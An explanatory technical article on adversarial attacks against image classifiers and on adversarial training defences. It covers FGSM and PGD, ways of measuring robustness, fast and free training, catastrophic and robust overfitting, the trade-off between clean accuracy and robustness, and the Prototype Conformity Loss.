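# Adversarial training and the PCL defence (Prototype Conformity Loss) for image classifiers

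## Adversarial examples, how robustness is measured, and what PCL stands for

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, truck or the digit 7. Neural networks do this very well on ordinary pictures but very badly on pictures altered to mislead them, even when the alteration is too faint for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported this weakness in 2013. Researchers have since proposed many remedies, most of which failed against careful attacks.

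Adversarial training is the defence that has held up best. The network learns from altered images, which the training program generates afresh against the network's current state. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues later proposed the Prototype Conformity Loss (PCL) in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). PCL adds a term to training that pushes the network's internal representations of different classes apart, and they tested it both alone and with adversarial training. Under stronger attacks introduced in 2020, adversarial training kept most of its measured robustness, while the released PCL model lost almost all of its own. Both results depend on how robustness is measured, which is the hard part of the subject.

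### From pixels to probabilities

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, which makes 3,072 values. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the inputs run from 0 to 1.

A convolutional network passes these numbers through many layers of small filters. Each filter slides across the image and gives a high output wherever it meets a certain local pattern, and later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones. What comes out near the end is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, called the features. A last layer holds one list of weights for each class. It multiplies the features by those weights, adds them up with a constant, and so produces one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax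 turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the logits are 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, so the classifier predicts "cat".

Training usually measures error with the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where y is the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a cat and 2.17 if it shows a dog. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and then shifts the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker can use the same method but hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and shift the pixels so that the loss rises.

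Most experiments in the field use one of five public collections of labelled images. MNIST has small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has colour photographs of the digits on buildings. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) calls it the most popular dataset for studying adversarial examples. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger pictures, which networks commonly process at 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 colour values).

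### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Without the limit, an attacker could change the classifier's answer by replacing the whole image, such as a cat with a truck. In their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that every defence come with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

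The goal may be any wrong answer at all (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). As for capabilities, the usual rule sets a perturbation budget, written ε, on the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′. The most common distance is the l∞ norm of the difference:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Under a budget of 8/255, every pixel value may change by up to 8 at the same time, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The main alternative, the l₂ norm, is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

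The size of the budget is a convention. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses 8/255 for the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. These values are small enough that the true class of the picture should not change. Papers from around 2019 often use 0.03, which is 7.65/255 and so very slightly easier to defend against. Mustafa and colleagues could use 0.3 for MNIST because its digits are almost pure black and white and stay legible under much larger changes.

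No one expects real attackers to respect an l∞ limit. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited, but defend it because it is precise and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Robustness under it does not guarantee robustness under those more realistic models, since a classifier can resist every change of up to 8/255 and still fail when someone rotates the picture.

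Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or has no access at all and works on a substitute model. Using a substitute often works because adversarial examples made against one network tend to fool others too. Defences should be tested against white-box attacks, following the principle from cryptography that security must not depend on keeping the method secret. White-box attacks should also succeed more often, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. If they succeed less often, the likely cause is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist.

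### Why small changes add up

It is not obvious that a change of 8 steps in 255 should matter to a classifier that copes with blur, shadow and odd angles. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs no more than a linear model. Take a score of the form

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n + b

and suppose the attacker may move each input by at most ε. The best plan is to raise xᵢ by ε wherever the weight wᵢ is positive and to lower it by ε wherever the weight is negative. Every term then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, or εmn if m is their average size.

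For a CIFAR image, n is 3,072. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314. Changing one input by ε then shifts the score by only about 0.0003 on average, but changing them all can shift it by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the right class was ahead by less than that, the answer changes. A network can withstand random noise of the same strength and still misclassify an attacked image, because the random changes mostly cancel. If the direction of each change were random and all the weights had size 0.01, the typical shift would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the attack's.

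Adversarial examples are easy to produce. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption and found that an image and its adversarial counterpart do not lie in the same linear region of the network. The network is also less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above therefore shows that small changes can add up, but not that this fully explains adversarial examples in deep networks.

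Other explanations are geometric. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined the set of all inputs that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. They estimate that this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images of a class, so any image lies close to the sets of every class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, which fits the theory, though the correlation doesn't show which causes which. PCL is based on a different explanation, from Mustafa and colleagues, that images of different classes end up too close together in feature space, so a small change to the input moves an image across the class boundary.

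### Two standard attacks

The linear argument also yields a recipe. Near a given image, the loss changes approximately in proportion to its gradient, so the largest increase within the budget comes from moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the Fast Gradient Sign Method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct class and ∇ₓ L for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function reduces each pixel's gradient to its direction, +1 or −1. The attack requires one gradient computation.

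On a curved loss surface the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide to what lies 8 steps away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The superscript t counts the steps and α is the step size. The symbol Π stands for projection, which under the l∞ norm is simple clipping: any value that has left the range from x − ε to x + ε goes back to the nearest end of it. Attackers also clip to the valid range of pixel values. The starting point x⁰ is usually a random point within the budget. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

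For example, a pixel with an original value of 120 and a budget of 8 must stay between 112 and 128. Say the random start puts it at 123, the step size is 2 and the gradient is positive at each step. The first step takes the pixel to 125 and the second to 127. A third would take it to 129, which is out of bounds, so clipping sets it to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign, in which case the next step takes it down to 126. The procedure updates all 3,072 values at the same time, and each gradient depends on the whole image, so a pixel may well change direction partway through. FGSM would have moved this pixel from 120 to 128 in one step, using a single gradient.

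PGD's extra steps make it a much stronger attack than FGSM. An undefended CIFAR-10 network that Mustafa and colleagues used as a baseline classified 90.80% of unaltered test images correctly. With a budget of 0.03, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 21.4%, and ten steps of PGD reduced it to 0.01%.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Two numbers summarise a defended classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy exactly as the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Those changes include leaving the image unaltered, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Both numbers are necessary. A program that labels every image "cat" is perfectly stable but is right only a tenth of the time on CIFAR-10. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*,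 averaged the 98 models on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and found a clean accuracy of 87.49% and a robust accuracy of 53.44%.

The second of those averages is not exact robust accuracy, which nobody can compute for a network of useful size. With 17 permitted whole-number values for each input, a single CIFAR image has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ variants. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly, and in practice "robust accuracy" means this count.

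Robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on the true value. An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but when an attack finds nothing, a better one might still succeed. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack breaks 400 of them. The measured robust accuracy is 50%. If a second attack breaks 60 of the remaining 500, the figure drops to 44%, and no further attack can raise it. Mathematical certificates, which prove that no permitted change to a given image alters the classifier's answer, provide a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value.

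Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report results in which the upper bound on robust accuracy fell under a stronger attack. Their adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-101 scored 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Both tests used the same 1,000 images and a budget of 4/255. For Swin-L, the most robust of their four networks, the scores were 63.9% and 62.3%. The PGD bound was fairly tight in these cases, but they could learn that only by running the stronger attack.

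PGD can fail much more badly than this, although Mądry and colleagues had good reason to trust it. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered closely, and they conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to the cross-entropy loss. The problem with the loss appears if all the logits in the earlier example are multiplied by 100. The classifier still gives the same answer to every picture, but the logits 3, 1 and 0 become 300, 100 and 0, and the probability of "cat" differs from 1 by only about e⁻²⁰⁰. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that difference to zero, so the computed gradient of the loss is exactly zero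 and PGD cannot move the picture from its starting point. The classifier is then counted as having withstood the attack. Croce and Hein found nearly the same problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, and dividing its logits by a constant was enough to make the attack work again.

Even a tight bound covers only the changes that the threat model allows. Reznik and colleagues generated pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched the human choices about half the time, no better than chance, while the majority view of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The chance-level result overstates the problem, because the pictures were designed to make the classifiers disagree. On the same pictures, 17 robust models not used to make them matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, well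 short of the 81.3% agreement between two people.

### The initials PCL

In work on adversarial examples, PCL normally means the Prototype Conformity Loss. Mustafa and colleagues use the initials this way in their released code, as does *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), which compares its own defence with theirs. One exception is *Mitigating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks in Very Deep Networks* (2020), which uses PCL for a component of its own defence and lists the method of Mustafa and colleagues separately as a baseline. Pixel-level contrastive learning, which has the same initials, is a separate idea and not a defence. In *Propagate Yourself* (2020), Xie, Lin and colleagues take two random crops of one image and train the network to give matching features to the same spot in both and different features to different spots. They then use the trained network as a starting point for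 object detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel). *Exploring Cross-Image Pixel Contrast for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) applies a similar loss to segmentation with labelled data.

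## How adversarial training developed from one-step to many-step attacks, 2014 to 2020

Adversarial training grew out of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images (shifted, cropped or mirrored) so that a network learns to ignore the alteration. Adversarial training instead uses an attack on the network to make the altered copies, which keep their original labels. Each update of the weights changes which images fool the network, so the training program has to keep making new copies. Szegedy and colleagues tried this in 2013, but their attack solved a slow optimisation problem for every image. Later researchers looked for an attack strong enough to train on and fast enough to run millions of times.

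### Training on one-step attacks

FGSM made the method practical because it requires only one gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of two losses, one on the clean image and one on its FGSM version:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)), y)

With this loss, the accuracy of an MNIST network on FGSM examples rose from 10.6% to 82.1%. Two networks trained on random noise within the same budget scored only 13.8% and 9.6%, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel. Training and testing both used FGSM, so these results could not show how the network would do against stronger attacks.

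Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested one-step adversarial training on ImageNet. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions. They varied the budget, the maximum change to any pixel, at random up to 16/255, because networks trained at one fixed budget resisted only attacks at that budget. Their attack took a single step towards the class that the network considered least likely. Training on it raised accuracy under the same attack at 16/255 from 29.5% to 73.9%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than a point. When they split the attack into many small steps, the adversarially trained network scored 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network trained only on unaltered images.

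They avoided training on FGSM itself because of a problem they called label leaking. A network they trained and tested on FGSM examples classified 87.0% of the attacked images correctly but only 76.6% of the clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, and the change follows a simple, predictable pattern, so the network can learn to infer the label from the pattern.

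Mądry and colleagues later found an even wider gap on CIFAR-10. Their FGSM-trained network scored 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under seven steps of PGD, both at 8/255. A network can reduce its loss on FGSM examples either by classifying correctly throughout the permitted range or by gradient masking, which means bending the loss surface near each image until the gradient there points in a harmless direction. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a typical symptom of masking, that FGSM-trained networks resist white-box attacks better than black-box ones. It also describes an attack that tries to get round the masking by taking a small random step before the gradient step. Mądry and colleagues' network still scored 95.0% under this attack, and it took several gradient steps to expose the weakness.

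Kurakin and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy, training on many-step attacks, but saw no benefit. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues made many-step training work. They started from a statement of what a robust classifier should achieve:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

δ is the change to the image, and E is the average over images and their labels. The attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the defender looks for weights that keep that loss small (the outer minimum). FGSM training fits the same formula, but it approximates the inner maximum with one step, which would be exact only if the loss were linear. If training could bring the true inner maximum close to zero for every image, no attack could fool the network with a permitted change.

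The outer problem has a complication. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on one image. When the weights change, the worst δ changes too, so the gradient of φ might seem to require knowing how the attacker would respond to every possible update. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, removes that need. If the loss has a continuous gradient in θ and a single change δ* attains the maximum, then

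∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The training program can therefore find the worst change, hold it fixed and take the ordinary gradient with respect to the weights.

The toy loss L = 2wδ − δ², with one weight w and one change δ, both between −1 and 1, illustrates the theorem. The worst change is δ = w, so the worst-case loss is w², and its slope at w = 0.5 is 1. If δ is instead fixed at 0.5, the loss is w − 0.25, and its slope is also 1. The slopes match because the loss is flat in δ at its maximum, so the small shift in the worst δ as w changes has no first-order effect on the loss.

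In practice, neither condition holds exactly. Common layers such as the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) put kinks in the loss, and PGD finds a local maximum that may not be the highest one. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks hardly matter because a computation almost never lands exactly on one. For local maxima, they guarantee only that the update lowers the loss at the adversarial examples PGD found. It may do nothing about worse examples that PGD missed, so the quality of the inner attack limits how well the method works.

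### The algorithm and its results

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let the attack change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, using seven PGD steps of size 2.

1. Take a batch of training images x with their labels y.
2. Draw a random starting change δ within the budget for each image.
3. Hold the weights fixed and improve δ with seven PGD steps.
4. Compute the loss on the final x + δ with the original labels, take the gradient with respect to the weights, and update them.
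5. Discard δ and go on to the next batch.

Seven steps of 2 can move a pixel value by up to 14, most of the way across the permitted range of 16. Unlike Goodfellow and colleagues, Madry and colleagues left clean images out of the loss. They also ran the attack only once per batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it is used.

They trained two residual networks (ResNets, in which shortcuts carry each block's input past it), one with layers ten times as wide as the other. These are their accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test set at 8/255:

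| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Compared with FGSM training, PGD training lowered accuracy by nearly 40 percentage points under FGSM attack and raised it by more than 40 under PGD attack. The wide PGD-trained network correctly classified 64.2% of black-box PGD examples, which were made on a separately trained copy of the network. The paper describes the CIFAR-10 robustness as "still far from satisfactory".

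Network size mattered more for PGD training than for ordinary training. Widening the network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points under PGD training but by only 2.5 under ordinary training. On MNIST, the smallest networks gave the same answer to every image after PGD training, although they classified well when trained on clean images. Mądry and colleagues explain that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary because it has to separate the whole box of permitted changes around each point, rather than only the points themselves.

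Their MNIST results were much better, partly because of the dataset. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, a network trained against 40-step attacks with a step size of 0.01 reached 98.8% clean accuracy and kept 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 random restarts. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter sets every pixel value below a threshold to zero, so moderate changes to a black background vanish. Thresholding suits digits that are almost pure black and white, but would destroy much of a colour photograph. It wasn't enough by itself even on MNIST. When they built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD could fool it on every test image.

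### The cost, and "free" training

Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, about as much computation as the weight update. Training with K attack steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as long as ordinary training. That is 8 times as long with the 7 steps used for CIFAR-10, and 41 times with the 40 used for MNIST. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports 5,418 minutes for seven-step training and 780 for ordinary training, about 7 times as long. Most groups lacked the computing power to train this way on ImageNet. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first PGD training at that scale, which used 53 machines with one graphics processor each.

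Shafahi and colleagues removed most of this extra computation by using each backward pass twice. A backward pass computes the gradient for the weights layer by layer, from the output towards the input, and continuing it to the pixels adds very little work. Their program therefore updates both the weights and the perturbation δ after every backward pass. Because each pass gives only one attack step, the program trains on the same batch m times in a row, letting δ build up. It then goes through the data 1/m as many times, so the total work stays the same as in ordinary training.

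With m = 8, their CIFAR-10 network trained in 785 minutes and reached 85.96% accuracy on clean images and 46.82% under a 20-step PGD attack. Seven-step PGD training gave 87.25% and 45.84%. A small m leaves the attack too weak, and with m = 2 accuracy under attack was 33.92%. Raising m from 8 to 10 lowered clean accuracy by two points without improving robustness.

In free training, δ carries over from one batch to the next even though the images are different. *SORA* (2026) explains this choice by universal perturbations, which are single changes that each fool a network on many images. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) doubted that an old δ was a good starting point for new images. They suspected that any nonzero start would work as well, and tested this by going back to FGSM.

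### "Fast" training and catastrophic overfitting

The "fast" method draws a random perturbation δ within the budget, takes one gradient step, clips δ back to the budget, and updates the weights. Each update takes two forward and two backward passes. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, FGSM training from a zero start gave 0.00% accuracy against 50-step PGD with 10 restarts. Starting from the previous batch's δ gave 42.37% and a random start gave 44.01%, which supports the suspicion that a nonzero start matters. Lengthening the step slightly to 10/255 raised accuracy to 46.06%.

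The improvement was real, at least on MNIST. Wong and colleagues used mathematical verification to compute the exact robust accuracy of small networks at a budget of 0.1, and found 96.8% for fast training and 96.7% for PGD training. On ImageNet at a budget of 2/255, fast training reached 43.4% in 12 hours, while free training reached 43.3% in 52 hours.

The claim that fast training is as effective as PGD training is too strong for CIFAR-10. The fast method used two speed-ups borrowed from ordinary training. One was a learning rate (the size of the weight updates) that rises and then falls, which reduces the number of epochs needed, and the other was lower-precision arithmetic. With the same speed-ups, seven-step PGD training reached 50.69% robust accuracy, more than four points above the fast method, but took 69 minutes instead of 12. Most of the time saved came from these speed-ups rather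 than from the weaker attack. The original PGD code needed 4,966 minutes to train a robust CIFAR-10 network. With the speed-ups and a different network, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes, and the fast method reached it in 6.3.

Fast training is also fragile. Wong and colleagues noticed that FGSM training often goes well for many epochs before accuracy under PGD drops to zero within an epoch or two, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. They named this catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it explains why earlier attempts at FGSM training failed. Their CIFAR-10 results show that the step size has a large effect. The third column below gives the typical Euclidean length of the change to an image, calculated from a uniform random start, one step and clipping.

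| Start | Step size | Length relative to plain FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | ε | 100% | 0.00% |
| Random | ε | 82% | 44.01% |
| Random | 1.25 ε | 89% | 46.06% |
| Random | 2 ε | 100% | 0.00% |

Wong and colleagues blamed both failed runs on a lack of variety in the changes to the images. Nearly every pixel value moved by exactly ε, so the network never trained on smaller changes and became robust only at the extremes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation by modifying PGD training and rejected it. The modified version reached 50.64% and standard PGD training 50.48%, so variety could not be essential. They argued instead that a random start helps by shortening the change on average, because the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance and one gradient step works better. This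 also explains their finding that the random start stops helping at larger budgets, where even a shortened step is too long.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a third explanation, that the random start matters because it lets the network recover once a collapse has begun. In its experiment, FGSM training without a random start stayed robust when the program switched to PGD for a few batches after each collapse. Fast training without the switch to PGD still collapsed after about 15,000 batches. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) also found that a random start only postponed the collapse, from about the 20th epoch to the 70th.

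The collapse is easy to detect. Wong and colleagues attacked one training batch with five steps of PGD after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy fell sharply. With this check, the two settings that had failed in the table scored 38.86% and 40.38%.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

PGD training can also fail, but more slowly. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robustness on the test set throughout training. Accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% soon after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on adversarial versions of the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. It is surprising because ordinary networks usually improve on test images, or at least don't get worse, when training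 continues long after they fit the training set.

The decline was about seven points on SVHN and CIFAR-100. Continuing to train a released ImageNet model reduced its robust accuracy at 4/255 from 37.3% to 14.5%. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline more gradual but lowered the peak. Wider networks were more robust at both the peak and the end of training, but their robustness still fell between the two.

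Early stopping is a simple remedy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them with PGD during training, and kept the weights that scored best. On a smaller network, these weights reached 53.1% on the test set, just below the run's best value of 53.3%. They also tried the usual remedies for overfitting, without stopping early. Penalties on large weights left the final network at 47.0% or less, blanking out patches of the training images gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Only extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, clearly improved on early stopping alone.

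Robust overfitting also distorts comparisons between defences. TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, which seemed much better than PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on stopping training early. When they also stopped PGD training early, it reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack. They concluded that early stopping alone could match almost all the recent gains over PGD training.

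### Later work on preventing both failures

Both problems remain. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, which early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network. After each update, the copy's weights move a small fraction of the way (often 0.05%) towards the current weights, so the copy follows the overall trend of training and smooths out the fluctuations.

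In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty methods with the same architecture and schedule. On CIFAR-10, averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training from 44.33% to 50.49%, while lowering clean accuracy by three points and adding almost no training time. The fast methods also used averaging, so the higher figure is the fair one to compare them with. The best two, both one-step methods, scored about 50% in roughly 40% of the time. But some fast methods remained unstable. One had a mean accuracy of 32.46% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points, and one of the two leaders on CIFAR-10 fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where PGD training with averaging reached 26.90%.

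Researchers still disagree about the causes. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes both failures to the loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. It argues that the network loses these features gradually during robust overfitting and loses almost all of them at once in catastrophic overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists other proposed remedies for robust overfitting, including learned smoothing and changes to how training treats the adversarial examples that cause most of it. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapsed network to one with a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular pattern in the input. They borrow remedies from backdoor research, such as retraining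 or resetting the affected weights and penalising unusually large ones.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the collapse. Pan saved the weights of an FGSM training run every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A copy of the model with averaged weights stayed at 44–46% under PGD throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, robustness fell by about three quarters but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, so training has almost no gradient to push the weights back. A weak test can also miss the collapse. Accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86% while accuracy under ten steps fell.

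Pan's remedy is to replace the current weights with the averaged weights whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. When combined with a one-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs, this prevented collapse in all four runs. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, level with PGD training with averaged weights, for about half the computation. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the reset by one epoch and reduced the final accuracy from 50.61% to 7.94%.

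Pan calculates that the four runs are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also does not prevent plain FGSM training from failing, since the averaged weights eventually drift as well. In one failed run of the underlying method, PGD accuracy stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test set vanished, so the reset would never have been triggered.

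## What robustness costs in clean accuracy, 2018 to today

Adversarial training makes networks worse at classifying unaltered images. The loss is tiny on MNIST and grows with the difficulty of the dataset. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Push Stricter to Decide Better*, report these accuracies for ordinary and PGD-trained networks, with 20 steps of PGD as the attack:

| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | PGD-trained, clean | Ordinary, attacked | PGD-trained, attacked |
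|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.50% | 99.41% | 0.07% | 96.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.80% | 85.23% | 0.00% | 48.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.76% | 60.29% | 0.00% | 26.84% |

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If all errors count equally, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network makes fewer errors than the ordinary network only when more than about 18% of its images are adversarial. For CIFAR-100 the threshold is about 41%. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues point out in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that a self-driving car mostly encounters regular street signs, so its designer might prefer the ordinary network. Both thresholds are lower if an error under attack does more harm than an ordinary one.

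Clean accuracy falls further as the perturbation budget grows. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), a CIFAR-10 network scored 92.20% on clean images after ordinary training. Adversarial training reduced this to 89.64% with a budget of 2/255, 86.54% with 4/255 and 79.57% with 8/255. Making half of each training batch clean raised the last figure to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. Differences in architecture do not explain the loss, since Bunzel still found a substantial gap between robust and ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

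Mustafa and colleagues claimed in 2019 that PCL avoided this loss. For adversarial training, researchers disagree about whether the loss is inevitable.

### A problem where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

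x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1

Suppose p is 0.95, d is 100 and η is 0.3. The strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. A single weak feature has the right sign 62% of the time, but averaging all 100 cancels most of the noise. The average has a mean of 0.3 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1. It has the wrong sign only when noise moves it more than three standard deviations against the label, so it classifies 99.87% of examples correctly. Ordinary training will therefore rely heavily on the weak features.

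An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.6 can shift the mean of each weak feature against the label, from 0.3 to −0.3. The average of the weak features is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the attacker cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training against attacks of this size makes a linear classifier give the weak features no weight. Its clean accuracy is therefore 95%, almost five points below what ordinary training could reach.

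A cleverer combination of the features cannot avoid the conflict. If the budget is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy can be at most 19δ. This limit is about 2.6% when clean accuracy is 99.87%, 19% when it is 99%, and 76% when it is 96%. At 95% clean accuracy, the two accuracies can be equal.

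The 19 is the ratio of examples whose strong feature is correct (95%) to those whose strong feature is wrong (5%). An attack on a class +1 example with a correct strong feature leaves that feature indicating +1 but makes the weak features look like those of class −1. Unattacked class −1 examples with a wrong strong feature have the same combination. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so it can classify the attacked example correctly only by misclassifying the unattacked one. Each point of clean accuracy given up therefore adds at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

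More training data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is in the data distribution. A smaller attack budget would help, because if the attacker can move each feature by only 0.1, the weak features keep a mean of 0.2 and their average still classifies 97.7% of examples correctly, which is better than the strong feature.

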